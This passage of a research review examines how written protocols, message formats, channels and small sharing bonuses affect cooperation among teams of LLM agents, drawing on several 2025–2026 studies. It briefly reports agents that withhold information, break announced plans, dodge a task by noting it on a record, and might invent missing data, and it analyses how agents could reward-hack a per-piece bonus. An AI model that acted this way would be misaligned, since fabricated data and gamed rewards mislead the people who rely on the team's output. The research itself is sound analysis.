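| o3-mini | 102.8 → 128.8 | +25.3% | 63.1% | 94.6% → 101.0% | 4.4 → 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.2 → 75.0 | +20.6% | 36.8% | 65.9% → 77.7% | 5.0 → 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 → 139.8 | +5.9% | 68.5% | 87.7% → 94.0% | 3.5 → 3.1 |
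| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161.0 → 164.8 | +2.4% | 80.8% | 108.1% → 79.2% | 3.1 → 2.8 |

The percentage gains exaggerate how much the weakest teams improved. GPT-4.1-mini's 64.4% gain amounts to fewer than eight tasks, which is within the margin of error on its new average. GPT-5-mini gained the most tasks, 78, and DeepSeek-R1 gained 73, which moved it from fourth place to a tie with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Yadav and colleagues point out that most models still fell short of the perfect-play score, and infer that instructions can't make up for the missing private reward. For the two best teams, a simpler explanation is the random turn order, which early in a run should delay about half of all tasks by a round. A task then takes 2.5 rounds on average instead of 2, and the team finishes about

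10 × 2 × 20 / 2.5 = 160 tasks.

DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro finished slightly more than that. They may have been close to the limit for teams that wait for requests, leaving little room for any reward to help.

### Do protocols repair competence or cooperation?

Yadav and colleagues conclude that protocols help models limited by competence, and they cite GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1 as examples. But GPT-5-mini gained the most from protocols even though their own probes had classed it among the cooperation failures. It had the highest score of all eight models when replies were automatic, so it had almost no competence failure to fix.

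The two models that did worst with automatic replies, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gained little from the protocol. Both stayed below 40% of the perfect-play score with it. They gained an average of 10 tasks, compared with 44 for the three models that scored above 90% with automatic replies. This pattern is closer to the opposite of the published claim.

One likely reason is that the protocol addresses both kinds of failure, since its second rule orders agents to share. Automatic replies provide a benchmark for that rule because they show what each team can do when sharing is certain. The protocol gave GPT-5-mini two thirds of the gain it got from automatic replies, compared with about 31% for o3-mini and 18% for o3. An order to share therefore seems to be nearly enough for GPT-5-mini, perhaps because it had lacked a clear instruction to give pieces away, but it is far from enough for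 o3.

The o3 agents finished 28 more tasks with the protocol, but apparently not because they became more willing to share. Their response rate fell slightly, and they exchanged about 1,000 messages per run with or without the protocol. They may have asked for more useful pieces or submitted more promptly. If so, the protocol fixed a competence failure, even though competence was not o3's main problem.

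With the protocol, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1 instead sent two thirds fewer messages per task, about as many as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their message counts also varied less, with the margin for both models shrinking from ±8.0 in ordinary runs to ±0.3 or less. Some teams in the ordinary runs had probably got stuck repeating requests, which the protocol prevented.

The limit of written rules is clearest with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its agents were bad at making requests, which was the problem the first rule addressed, but they finished only 75 tasks with the rule, compared with 176 when software made the requests for them. An agent told to ask for everything it needs can still misread the directory, skip a piece or get a name wrong. If a model fails in this way, a builder should have code do the step instead.

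The experiment tested all three rules together, so these explanations of which rule helped are still guesses. Testing three more versions of the prompt, each leaving out one rule, would largely answer the question. If GPT-5-mini kept its gain without the second rule, that would mean its original problem was not unwillingness to cooperate.

### Written rules and newer models

Much newer models can also gain a great deal from explicit rules. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, simulated a fully booked clinic in which each caller had a separate agent. To get an urgent patient seen the same day, an agent had to move a routine appointment and rebook the displaced patient. In the harder scenarios, the facts about a patient arrived over several calls. In 80% of the cases where Claude Opus 5 agents failed a patient in these scenarios, some agent had all the facts by the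 end but did not act on them.

The most effective instructions required agents to check the day's booked appointments before offering an urgent caller anything else, act on news about a patient even if it came from somebody else, and book the patient before turning to other work. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Claude Sonnet 5. Both teams beat a single agent that handled all the callers, though that agent didn't have the added rules.

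Paliskara and colleagues also tried three versions of the rules. For Opus 5, the results were within two points of each other. For Sonnet 5, replacing the rule about second-hand news with one against repeated searching lowered success to 82.9%. The clinic rules are much more specific than "Optimal Policy". They list evasions that agents had used, such as writing the news on the caller's record, which "does not count as handled". Paliskara and colleagues tested the rules in the same 24 scenarios where they had observed the failures, so the gain could be smaller in a new clinic.

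Longer prompts do not by themselves fix weak cooperation. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of agents that built a computer game over 12 hours. Some prompts assigned roles such as programming or play-testing, and others put one agent in charge as chief executive. Neither made much difference compared with a prompt that only told agents to form teams, and the games were bad in every version. A role defines what an agent is responsible for, but not when to pass something on or to whom. A general instruction to collaborate also leaves this out. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, a 2026 paper on teams with a lead agent, workers sent each other less than one message per task even when instructed to collaborate.

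Some of the latest models share without any instruction. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) gave groups of five identical agents the same hidden mathematical functions to predict, with a limited number of test queries each. The prompt mentioned a message board but didn't ask the agents to use it, and each agent's score depended only on its own predictions. Google's Gemini 4 Argon posted about 29 messages per run, and its average score rose from 0.629 without the board to 0.943 with it. Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 didn't post any messages.

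Nobody had asked the silent models to share, so a protocol might be all they need. Claude Fable 5.1's agents mostly solved the functions alone and then posted a summary, and with larger query budgets no teammate ever read the summaries. Such a model needs a different rule that specifies when to post and when to read.

### Turning a vague instruction into a protocol

Suppose four agents are preparing a software release. Each looks after one component, holds its change log and test results, and has to write release notes that sometimes depend on the other components. Their prompt is "Write the release notes together. Cooperate and share anything useful." To turn this prompt into a protocol, a builder has to make four choices.

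If there is a directory, agents should ask the listed holders and name the exact item they need. Eichhorn and colleagues found that when queries were scarcest, even good communicators such as GPT-6 Astra often asked for general advice instead of specific data, and gained little. Agents should also ask more than one holder in case one doesn't answer. If each holder answers in time with an independent probability of 80%, an agent that needs four items and asks one holder for each gets all four 41% of the time. Asking two holders per item raises this to 85%. Asking every holder adds little more and can overload the team with requests.

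Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, tested whether an agent should send information before a teammate asks for it. One agent held a table of answers, the other knew which entry was needed, and messages were limited to 64 tokens (short chunks of text). When the second agent asked for the entry, the pair got 100 out of 100 answers right. When the first agent instead sent as much of the table as would fit, they got 74. The two methods did equally well when both agents knew which entry was needed. Agents should therefore send information unasked when they can tell what a teammate needs, or when everything fits into one short message.

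The rule to ask first also fails if the agent doesn't ask. Google's small Gemma model left out the question in 32 of 50 exchanges, and did slightly worse with the rule than without it.

Agents can send unlimited messages in the sharing experiment, so sending everything in the first round should beat "Optimal Policy" by a wide margin. The second rule covers only requested information and may discourage agents from sending anything else. Gemini 2.5 Pro's response rate fell from 108.1% to 79.2% with the protocol, which would make sense if its agents had stopped sending pieces unasked.

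Agents can safely submit immediately in the sharing experiment because the system rejects incomplete tasks, but in other work doing so can be the main mistake. Paliskara and colleagues also had agents place group orders in which one user had a special request. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but had the message in its context only 47% to 67% of the time. Written rules against early checkout and against overriding teammates helped only partly. A software check that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages worked better. In reruns of failed Opus 5 orders, the team honoured the request 73.1% of the time with the check and 45.5% without it. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 62.3% and 30.3%.

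"Optimal Policy" has no rule for what an agent should do if nobody replies. In the sample prompt, agent 4 has repeatedly asked agents 5 and 10 for the Region 5 data but has never asked agent 2, which also holds it. With a random turn order, a willing holder may need until the end of the next round to answer, so an agent should wait until its second turn after asking before it tries another holder. After that, it should ask a team lead or a person. It also needs permission to report that data is missing, because an agent under pressure to finish may invent the data.

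The rules should also cover promises. *CooperBench* (2026), a test of coding agents that work in teams, found that agents often announced plans and then didn't follow them. Having an agent send an item immediately is safer than letting it promise to send it later.

For the release team, the result could read:

1. List the facts you still need. Ask two holders for each one, or the only holder, and name the exact item.
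2. If a teammate asks for something you have, send it on this turn, before your own work. You keep your copy. Every agent on the team has this rule.
3. If you change something that another component uses, tell its agent without waiting for a request.
4. Read all waiting messages before you submit. If nothing is missing, submit on the same turn.
5. If you have no answer by your second turn after asking, try another holder, then the team lead. Work on something else in the meantime. Never guess a missing fact; report what is missing and whom you asked.

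Software can enforce parts of this list, such as the check for unread messages in the fourth rule. The second rule is harder to enforce because the software would have to track what each agent holds and detect requests in free text. Even with a direct order to share, o3 seems to have followed this rule no more often than before.

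## Fixed message formats and channels in other team tasks

Researchers use the word "protocol" for three different things. Rules of conduct, such as "Optimal Policy", specify which steps an agent should take and when. A message format specifies what each message must contain and in what form. Channel rules determine who may write to whom, or whether agents can write to each other at all. Many experiments change more than one of these, so a reported gain from "a protocol" may come from any of them.

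A fixed message format can help when teammates misread each other, but it doesn't make an agent reply. In the sharing experiment, agents already had a fixed command for sending a piece and its value, and o3 still withheld pieces.

To see what a format changes, suppose an agent on the release team writes this to the agent that looks after payments:

> I'm fairly sure the login test fails because of the new session timeout, since it passes when I set the timeout back to 30 minutes. Payments may read the same setting, but I haven't looked. Could you check before we write the notes?

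In one of the formats tested by Bai and Shi (2026), in *MAS-PromptBench*, agents fill in fields for status, summary, confidence, supporting evidence and next action. The same message would look roughly like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Status | Waiting for a teammate |
| Summary | The new session timeout breaks the login test |
| Confidence | High |
| Evidence | The test passes with the timeout at 30 minutes |
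| Next action | Payments agent: check whether payments reads the timeout setting |

The recipient will always find the request in the same place, and software can reject a message without evidence. But the format has no field for the sender's suspicion about payments, and a reader could think "high" applies to that suspicion too.

### What pairs lose in free conversation

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Gap*, tested how well agents collaborate without a fixed message format. Two agents each saw about half the cells of a 6×6 maze and had to agree on every move. They got no guidance on how to communicate, apart from a phrase for ending the conversation. Nearly all of the 32 models tested did reliably worse paired with a copy of themselves than working alone.

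One pair of grok-3 agents failed because the first gave coordinates as (row, column) and the second as (column, row). The start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) are written the same way in both orders, so neither agent noticed. The first agent eventually accepted that a cell it could see was open must be a wall. Both agents had shared what they knew, and one sentence specifying the order of the coordinates would have prevented the mistake.

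Some models supply that sentence themselves. In the opening message printed in the paper, o3 labelled every cell by row and column, said where the numbering started, and asked about specific hidden cells. GPT-4.1-mini described only the cells next to the start. On a scale where 1 means reaching the goal, pairs of o3 agents averaged 0.88 and pairs of GPT-4.1-mini agents averaged 0.39. Mixed pairs scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did, apparently because the second speaker tended to copy the first speaker's style.

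Davidson and colleagues then had o3 write only the opening message and left the rest to two copies of GPT-4.1-mini. This greatly improved the copies' results, even though o3 had seen only half the maze and couldn't give them a solution. Bringing o3 in later helped less. A builder can therefore set a format by writing a good first message.

o3 withheld pieces in the sharing experiment, but it volunteered its entire view in the maze task, which had no individual scores and nothing to trade. Its withholding may come more from the set-up than from a general reluctance to share.

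Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, extended the comparison to 32 kinds of puzzle and 11 models. They define the cost of collaboration as

tax = score of one agent with all the information − score of two agents with part of it each.

Pairs of identical agents lost about 28% of the solo score on average, and the weakest models lost about half. Most of the loss came from the conversation rather than from combining the two parts, since a single agent that received both parts separately kept 93% to 99% of its full score.

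To reduce the loss, Sun and colleagues added four clauses to the prompt, two mainly about the form of messages and two about conduct. Together, the clauses recovered 38.3% of the loss. The researchers also left out one clause at a time, which gives an idea of how much each contributed.

| Clause left out | Type | Share of the loss recovered by the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Cite the source of every value | Format | 27.7% ± 15.1 |
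| Ask the partner a specific question early on | Conduct | 18.4% ± 13.4 |
| Write a "combined state" block before proposing an answer | Format | 36.3% ± 13.5 |
| Recompute the partner's answer before accepting it | Conduct | 9.9% ± 13.4 |

The block with the fixed heading made almost no difference to the total, while removing the instruction to recompute eliminated most of the gain. The margins of error are wide, and only the second effect clearly exceeds them. Still, the results suggest that the conduct clauses contributed more to the gain than the fixed-heading block did.

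The size of the gain is also uncertain. The gain is 0.079 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the main results, but an appendix gives average scores of 0.402 before and 0.439 after, a gain of 0.037. With the clauses, conversations took fewer turns (15.9 instead of 18.2) but contained 43% more text.

### Separating the format from memory and routing

Chu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *MASBench*, tested a "protocol" in three kinds of task, and it meant something different in each.

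In the first task, two agents answered a question for which each held part of the evidence. The protocol gave them separate message types for requests, evidence and final answers. Scores, which measured word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100, rose for all five models. The gains ranged from 0.8 points for DeepSeek-v3.2 (54.4 to 55.2) to 7.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest model (26.1 to 33.5). The agents also wrote 45% to 73% less text to each other. This is the benchmark's closest test of a format alone, although a message type for requests also reminds agents to ask.

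The second task was to find a 20-minute meeting slot that suited five agents with private calendars. When agents negotiated freely but kept a structured record of possible and rejected times, they succeeded in 2% to 40% of cases, depending on the model. Adding a procedure of searching, proposing and voting raised success rates to between 42% and 63.5%. GPT-5-nano improved the most, from 2% to 42%.

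These are by far the largest gains from a protocol in the benchmark, but most of the change was in how the agents behaved. The procedure gives each agent a point at which to check a proposed time against its own calendar. It also required more text, with three of the four models writing at least twice as much as they did with neither the record nor the procedure.

In the third task, four to eight agents collected resources on a map that each could only partly see. Chu and colleagues added the mechanisms one by one. Memory stored what an agent had discovered, routing let the agent decide whether to send a message and to whom, and the format gave each message fields for the sender's state, observations and plans.

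| Model | No memory or messages | With memory | With memory and routing | With all three | Message text saved by the format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 42.6 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 60.7 | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23.9 | 25.8 | 28.6 | 30.4 | 20% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 | 50.1 | 59.0 | 60.1 | 27% |
| Qwen-Plus | 38.7 | 53.4 | 59.8 | 62.1 | 39% |

Every model did best with all three together, but the format added only 1.1 to 2.3 points. Choosing the right recipient mattered more. Without the format, agents scored 2.4 to 6.6 points lower when they wrote to a random teammate than when they used routing. Qwen-Plus did no better with messages to random teammates than with no messages.

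The format's main benefit here was shorter messages, which can be useful even without a higher score because every message takes up space in an agent's prompt.

The models in this benchmark are small or have newer successors. In the question task, the two weakest models gained more than the other three, so a current frontier model might gain little from the same message types.

### Formats and optimised prompts

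Bai and Shi instead asked how much a team improves when software rewrites its prompts. Their optimisers run the team, examine the results, and revise each agent's instructions in turn. Bai and Shi compared free-form messages with a semi-structured format, in which agents fill in a few fields in their own words, and a structured format, which also restricts what each field can contain. They tested the teams on programming problems and on questions that require several facts.

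The main optimiser raised the average score by 1.6 points with free messages, 2.4 with semi-structured ones and 4.3 with structured ones. These gains come from better prompts under each format. Comparing the formats themselves requires each team's starting and final scores.

| Format | Original prompts | After the main optimiser | After the second optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 21.1 | 22.8 | 21.3 |
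| Semi-structured | 18.6 | 21.0 | 23.4 |
| Structured | 17.9 | 22.1 | 24.1 |

With the original prompts, the structured teams scored 3.2 points lower than the free ones. The main optimiser closed most of that gap, and the second optimiser put the structured teams 2.8 points ahead. A builder who adds a strict format to existing prompts could therefore see the score fall, and may need to revise the instructions before the format raises it.

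A quarter of these results come from teams whose members vote on an answer without writing to each other. The format can affect only how each member writes its own answer, yet the teams scored 28 on the questions in free text and 22 in the structured format. Filling in fields may make a model's answers worse. The gap could also be noise, because the test seems, from the scores, to have had about 100 questions, and at that size a score near 25% has a standard error of more than four points.

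Without the teams that only vote, the average gains with the main optimiser are 0.5, 2.5 and 4.0 points, and the structured teams finish only about one point ahead of the free ones. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on the vote-only teams.

### A routing task where free text often did better

Fixed fields should work best when messages are all alike and their content must arrive unchanged. Kostromin, Sakhovskiy and Budennyy (2026) built such a task in *CypherMAS*. Each of 25 agents holds an encrypted message and the key to another agent's message. Each agent knows who holds the key to its own message but can write only to its neighbours in a fixed network. The message has to pass from agent to agent until it reaches the keyholder, and the decrypted text has to come back.

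In the strict mode, agents used three message types with fixed fields, for requesting a decryption, returning one, and forwarding. In the free mode, they could write anything. Across four network shapes, free text raised average success for seven of the eleven models and lowered it for the other four. Qwen3.8-27B improved from 83% to 97%, mostly because it did much better on the two shapes with long routes. Gemma4-31B fell from 94% to 87%.

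Several weak models gained only on networks with short routes. For example, Qwen3.5-9B went from 1% to 48% on a star-shaped network, where all messages pass through one central agent. Kostromin and colleagues point out that a single sentence can carry the full routing instruction on such networks. The strict forwarding message has fields for the owner, the encrypted text and the next agent, but none for the rest of the route. The size of the gain is very uncertain because there were only three runs and the free-text results had a standard deviation of 42 points.

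The effect on the number of messages also depended on the model, so it would have been hard to predict from the task alone. On a chain of agents, Qwen3.6-27B sent 1,156 messages in free text, where wordy requests led to further rounds of confirmation, and 549 in the strict mode. GLM-5.2 sent 573 in free text and 1,248 in the strict mode, where 45% of its messages were duplicates.

Neither mode helped the two gpt-oss models, which almost never succeeded. They couldn't send several messages in one turn, so when two requests arrived together, they handled one and dropped the other.

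One clear advantage of strict messages was that software could label each one as misrouted, dropped or duplicated. A builder might therefore use a strict format while diagnosing problems in a team, even if free text gives slightly better results. The experiment tested only open-weight models and left out the ambiguity of real requests.

### Adding and removing a channel

More communication does not always help. The coding teams in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* had to rebuild programs they could run without seeing the source code. A lead agent divided the work and received each worker's result at the end. The researchers then added a tool that let any two agents message each other while they worked.

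The messaging tool didn't improve results for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol or the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra. Teams of GPT-5.6 Luna, the weakest of the three, lost 4.4 to 7.1 points. It isn't clear why, but extra messages may distract a weaker model from its own work. In Sol teams with detailed instructions, 84% of the messages went to the lead, which would have received the workers' results anyway. All the messages were free text, so the experiment shows the effect of an added channel but doesn't test message formats.

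Messages helped much more in the survival game from *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026), in which teams of three gather materials, make tools and fight. Some tasks succeed only if agents act on the same target at the same moment, or one after the other within a short time. Without messages, Gemini 3.1 Pro's coordination score fell from 17.5% to 5.3%, and Gemma 4 31B's from 8.8% to 3.8%. Their scores on the rest of the game changed much less.

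About 36% of Gemini's messages and 22% of Gemma's were about timing. An agent can't see that a teammate plans to strike a rock on the next turn, and learning of it a turn later is useless. The coding workers, by contrast, mostly sent reports that could wait.

Tessera and colleagues also tried six teams of different models. All six coordinated worse than uniform teams of the same models, by an average of 3.3 percentage points. One possible reason is that the models used different conventions, like the two ways of writing maze coordinates. If so, a shared format should help mixed teams more than uniform ones, but the researchers didn't test this.

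### Deciding whether to fix the format

A builder should first check that a message gives its recipient new information in time to use it. If it does, a fixed format is most promising when messages contain the same few items each time and a misreading would cause serious problems, as with coordinates, units and version numbers. It is also worth trying when long messages take up too much of the prompt, when software has to read the messages, or when the agents converse poorly.

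Free text is safer when agents have to pass on doubts, reasons or unusual instructions that a designer can't foresee. It may also be enough for strong models that agree on conventions without help. Davidson and colleagues add that nobody can impose a format on agents that another organisation controls. For such teams, a clear opening message is more practical.

The release team could combine the two. Each request would name the component, the version and the exact fact needed. Each reply would repeat those fields and add the value and its source, and both would have a space for free notes. None of these experiments tested that combination, so the builder should compare it with ordinary messages while keeping the rules of conduct and the channels the same. The comparison should count all the text the team writes, including repeated requests, and cover every model the team will use. Qwen3.6-27B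 and Qwen3.8-27B did better with opposite formats, even though they are the same size and from the same family.

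## Paying a small bonus for each piece shared

Ordering o3 agents to share information barely changed their response rate, and their teams still finished less than a third as many tasks as the scripted team. Yadav and colleagues also tried paid sharing, in which an agent earned $1,000 for each piece of information it delivered to a teammate. This bonus was added to task revenue and did not reduce anyone else's revenue.

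Like all revenue in the experiment, the bonus exists only as text in the prompt. The researchers didn't train any model on it, so it could affect an agent only through what the agent read, not by changing the model's weights as a training reward does.

### Why a model might respond to money it can't receive

Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, suggest that models may role-play wanting the rewards in a scenario, perhaps because they learned in training to score well on anything that looks like a test. They tested three models in a simulation where agents earn credits to pay for their own upkeep. All three consistently chose more credits over fewer when nothing else differed.

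Claude Fable 5.1 gave a credit for almost any other agent the same weight as one for itself. GPT-5.6 Sol did so only when the prompt described the other agent as its own continuation, a "fork" of itself, or a model with similar goals. A sharing bonus should therefore add little for a model like Fable, which already takes a teammate's gain into account. For a model like Sol, saying that the teammates have the same goal might be enough. Perrault and Wilder warn, however, that changing the framing can greatly alter these choices.

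Promising a model a reward for good work often doesn't improve the work. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, found that offering models a tip had no meaningful effect on their scores on difficult academic benchmarks. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first identified which outcomes, such as particular policies, each of seven models preferred. They then told the models that a sponsor would fund one of these outcomes if their essay or translation won a competition. Blind judges chose work done for a preferred outcome over work done for a less preferred one 51.2% of the time, which is about chance. When the prompt simply urged the model to do well, its work won 76.8% of the time.

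The sharing bonus may work partly as an instruction. It rewards one specific action that any agent holding a piece can take, whereas a tip for a correct answer doesn't tell a model how to find the answer. An agent that reads about the $1,000 also learns that whoever wrote the prompt wants it to send pieces. Yadav and colleagues don't print the sentence that announced the bonus, so it is hard to judge how much it resembled an order. A builder could separate the effect of the payment from that of the instruction with a prompt that counts each agent's deliveries but pays nothing for them.

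Whether the payment is worded as a gain or a loss may also matter. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that offering money had mixed effects, but that threatening to take money away worked better than promising it for every model except Llama 3. A sharing bonus could therefore give each agent a starting balance and deduct $1,000 for each request it could have answered but didn't. Yadav and colleagues tested only the promise of a gain.

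### The payoff and the size of the bonus

With the bonus, an agent's own revenue becomes

R_i = $10,000 × (tasks that agent i submits) + $1,000 × (new pieces that agent i truthfully delivers).

With a bonus of b dollars, sharing a piece raises R_i by b instead of leaving it unchanged. An agent that maximizes only R_i, and loses nothing by sharing, should therefore send the piece for any positive b, even one cent.

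Yadav and colleagues call their incentive "tiny" because $1,000 is 10% of what a task earns. But they pay it for each piece, and a task needs four. An agent starts with 10 of the 100 pieces, so a new task lacks

4 × 90/100 = 3.6 pieces

on average. Delivering them all pays $3,600, or 36% of the task's value.

The percentage falls during a run because agents keep the pieces they receive. On a team that finishes 204 tasks, each agent works through about 20.4 of them. Any given piece has a 4% chance of being in a given task, so the chance that an agent needs it at least once is

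1 − 0.96^20.4 ≈ 57%.

Each agent therefore needs about 51 of the 90 pieces it lacks at the start. Across the team, that comes to about 510 deliveries and $510,000 in bonuses, or 25% of the team's $2.04 million in task revenue.

Since the money is imaginary, a large bonus costs the builder no more than a small one. But the results come from bonuses that made up a substantial part of an agent's stated income, so they don't show that a nominal bonus would work.

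In theory, a small bonus should encourage sharing, but language models don't always respond to payoffs as theory predicts. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had five models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and multiplied all the payoffs by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000. This leaves the game strategically unchanged, so a player who cares only about the payoffs should behave the same at every scale. Cooperation nevertheless changed substantially, often in opposite directions for different models. A bonus of 0.1 points on a 1-point task may therefore work differently from $1,000 on a $10,000 task. Builders should test several amounts with the model they plan to use, and keep the units the same.

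### When a positive amount may not be enough

The one-cent argument fails if an agent wants to finish ahead of its teammates on the revenue board. Suppose it compares its revenue with the average of the other nine. Sending the last piece for a task earns the sender $1,000 and the recipient $10,000, which raises the average of the nine by $1,111, so the sender loses $111 relative to that average. If the agent instead credits each of the 3.6 missing pieces with an equal part of the task's value, a delivery is worth $2,778 to the recipient and raises the average by only $309, so the sender gains relative to the average. An agent that compares itself only with the recipient falls relative to it in both cases.

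Agents may also keep bargaining despite the bonus. An agent that demands a piece in return still collects $1,000 once the swap goes through, so it loses the money only if the swap fails or another holder delivers the piece first. The second risk increases as more agents get copies. The only holder of a piece can earn $9,000 by sending it to all nine teammates at once, but if it sends the piece to just one, that teammate can forward it and collect the other bonuses.

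The bonus may also give agents that follow the group instruction another reason to share. If it counts as revenue, each delivery adds $1,000 to the group total W. So when a team improves with the bonus, its agents weren't necessarily pursuing their own revenue before.

### Results for the eight models

The table compares the ordinary runs with the runs that paid the bonus.

| Model | Tasks completed | Change | Share of perfect-play score with bonus | Response rate | Messages per task |
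|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34.4 → 100.0 | +190.7% | 49.0% | 60.1% → 68.6% | 29.0 → 13.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 → 137.3 | +74.5% | 67.3% | 45.4% → 59.5% | 10.6 → 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5 → 137.3 | +46.8% | 67.3% | 52.0% → 62.2% | 10.3 → 5.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 → 14.2 | +20.3% | 7.0% | 77.0% → 82.4% | 24.0 → 17.5 |
| o3-mini | 102.8 → 123.0 | +19.6% | 60.3% | 94.6% → 103.7% | 4.4 → 3.5 |
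| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.2 → 68.2 | +9.6% | 33.4% | 65.9% → 73.6% | 5.0 → 4.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161.0 → 162.8 | +1.1% | 79.8% | 108.1% → 126.2% | 3.1 → 3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 → 125.8 | −4.7% | 61.7% | 87.7% → 75.4% | 3.5 → 4.4 |

GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and o3 clearly improved. The 20-task gain for o3-mini is about as large as the combined margin of error on its two averages. The other four models changed by less than the margin of error on their new averages alone. Claude Sonnet 4's margin grew from 9.6 to 24.6 tasks, so its lower average may come from one or two bad runs.

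Yadav and colleagues report five runs per condition, but five whole numbers can't average 137.3, so at least some of these averages must come from a different number of runs.

Yadav and colleagues conclude that small incentives lead models that had been withholding information to cooperate. The results for o3 fit this conclusion. It finished 66 more tasks with the bonus than without it, and was the only one of the eight models to finish more tasks with the bonus than with the explicit protocol.

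The conclusion holds less well for the other two models with the same diagnosis. GPT-5-mini did at least as well with the protocol as with the bonus, finishing 156.8 tasks compared with 137.3, and its response rate was slightly higher (62.0% compared with 59.5%). The o3-mini agents already answered nearly all requests in ordinary runs, so there was little withholding for a bonus to fix.

DeepSeek-R1 answered more requests with the bonus than with the protocol, yet finished 29 fewer tasks. This may be because the protocol also covers asking and submitting, which the bonus doesn't. For most models, then, a builder should try written rules first and add a bonus if agents still don't answer. Yadav and colleagues tested each remedy separately, so their combined effect is unknown.

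### How o3's output tripled

The bonus pays for deliveries, but o3's response rate rose by only 8.5 percentage points. That rise could be noise, since the margin of error on the original rate was 10.6 points. Pipeline efficiency rose much more, from 44.6% to 77.4%, which suggests that the bonus for sharing mainly improved submitting.

A small rise in the response rate can have a large effect, however, because a task is worth nothing until every piece has arrived. Suppose an agent requests each of 3.6 missing pieces once, and each request has an independent chance of an answer equal to the response rate. The chance that all of them arrive is

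0.601^3.6 ≈ 16% before and 0.686^3.6 ≈ 26% with the bonus.

That is 1.6 times as high. Output was 2.9 times as high, so this increase accounts for only part of the gain.

The pipeline figures are harder to interpret, because both 77.4% and o3's original 44.6% are lower than the published definition allows. Still, the rise probably means ready tasks waited less. The same measure reached 100% when the system answered o3's requests automatically. Perhaps agents that don't have to chase missing pieces lose track of their finished tasks less often.

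The protocol runs help separate the effect of better submission from that of more replies. With the protocol, o3's pipeline efficiency was 73.3%, almost as high as with the bonus, but its response rate was 56.5% and it finished 62.8 tasks. With the bonus, its response rate was 12 percentage points higher and it finished 37 more tasks. Better submission alone therefore wasn't enough to match the bonus result, and the extra replies probably account for much of the difference.

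Faster replies may have helped as well. The response rate gives a delivery the same credit whether it comes at once or five rounds later. Each agent has two places for open tasks, so a team has 20 places for 20 rounds. In ordinary runs, an o3 team finished one task per place every

20 × 20 / 34.4 ≈ 11.6 rounds,

and with the bonus it took 4. The scripted team takes about 2. Since a second copy of a piece earns nothing, the bonus gives each holder a reason to answer before the others do. Yadav and colleagues don't report how long replies took, but a builder can easily log the number of rounds between a request and its delivery.

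For o3, the bonus produced only 41% of the gain that automatic replies did. An agent trying to maximise its own revenue would have shared much more. It could have earned $90,000 by sending its ten original pieces to all nine teammates in round 1, whereas the average o3 agent earned $34,400 from tasks in a whole ordinary run. Few agents are likely to have done this, because a team that had all its pieces from round 2 should have finished far more than 100 tasks.

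So o3's agents weren't simply maximising their stated income. They weren't just responding to a clearer instruction either, since the protocol's direct order to send requested pieces hadn't raised their response rate. The possible misunderstanding about copies could explain both facts. If an agent thinks it loses whatever it sends, it believes that following the order means giving something up, and the bonus partly makes up for that loss.

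### What agents could gain by gaming the bonus

A reward can encourage behaviour that earns it without achieving its purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. Yadav and colleagues write that their bonus avoids this because the system cancels duplicate transfers. An agent can't get paid twice for sending the same piece to the same teammate, so a run contains at most

100 pieces × 9 recipients = 900 paid deliveries.

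These bonuses could still pay $900,000, or 44% of the perfect-play revenue. If they counted as revenue, a team that sent everything to everyone and never submitted a task would have exceeded the task revenue of four of the eight teams in ordinary runs. This is a good reason to count only finished tasks when judging a team.

In this environment, though, sending everything is useful. If all agents did it in round 1, the team could finish about 380 tasks, or 38 per agent, and each agent would eventually use about

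1 − 0.96^38 ≈ 79%

of the pieces it received. The company would come out ahead even if it had to pay the bonuses in real money. It would keep $3.8 million − $0.9 million = $2.9 million, compared with about $1.5 million from a scripted team that earned bonuses only for needed pieces. The greediest response to the bonus is also the best one for the team.

A few agents sent pieces that nobody had requested, which raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's response rate to 126.2% and o3-mini's above 100%. Gemini finished only about two more tasks than before, so its extra deliveries made little difference to the total.

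Unrequested sending works here because each piece takes one line in the recipient's inventory, never goes out of date, and may be needed for a later task. If the pieces were long documents and agents had only their two current tasks to finish, each would need about 7 of the 90 documents its teammates sent. The bonus would then reward sending about 12 irrelevant documents for every relevant one. The agent would have to search through all of them, or might drop something important from its context to make room.

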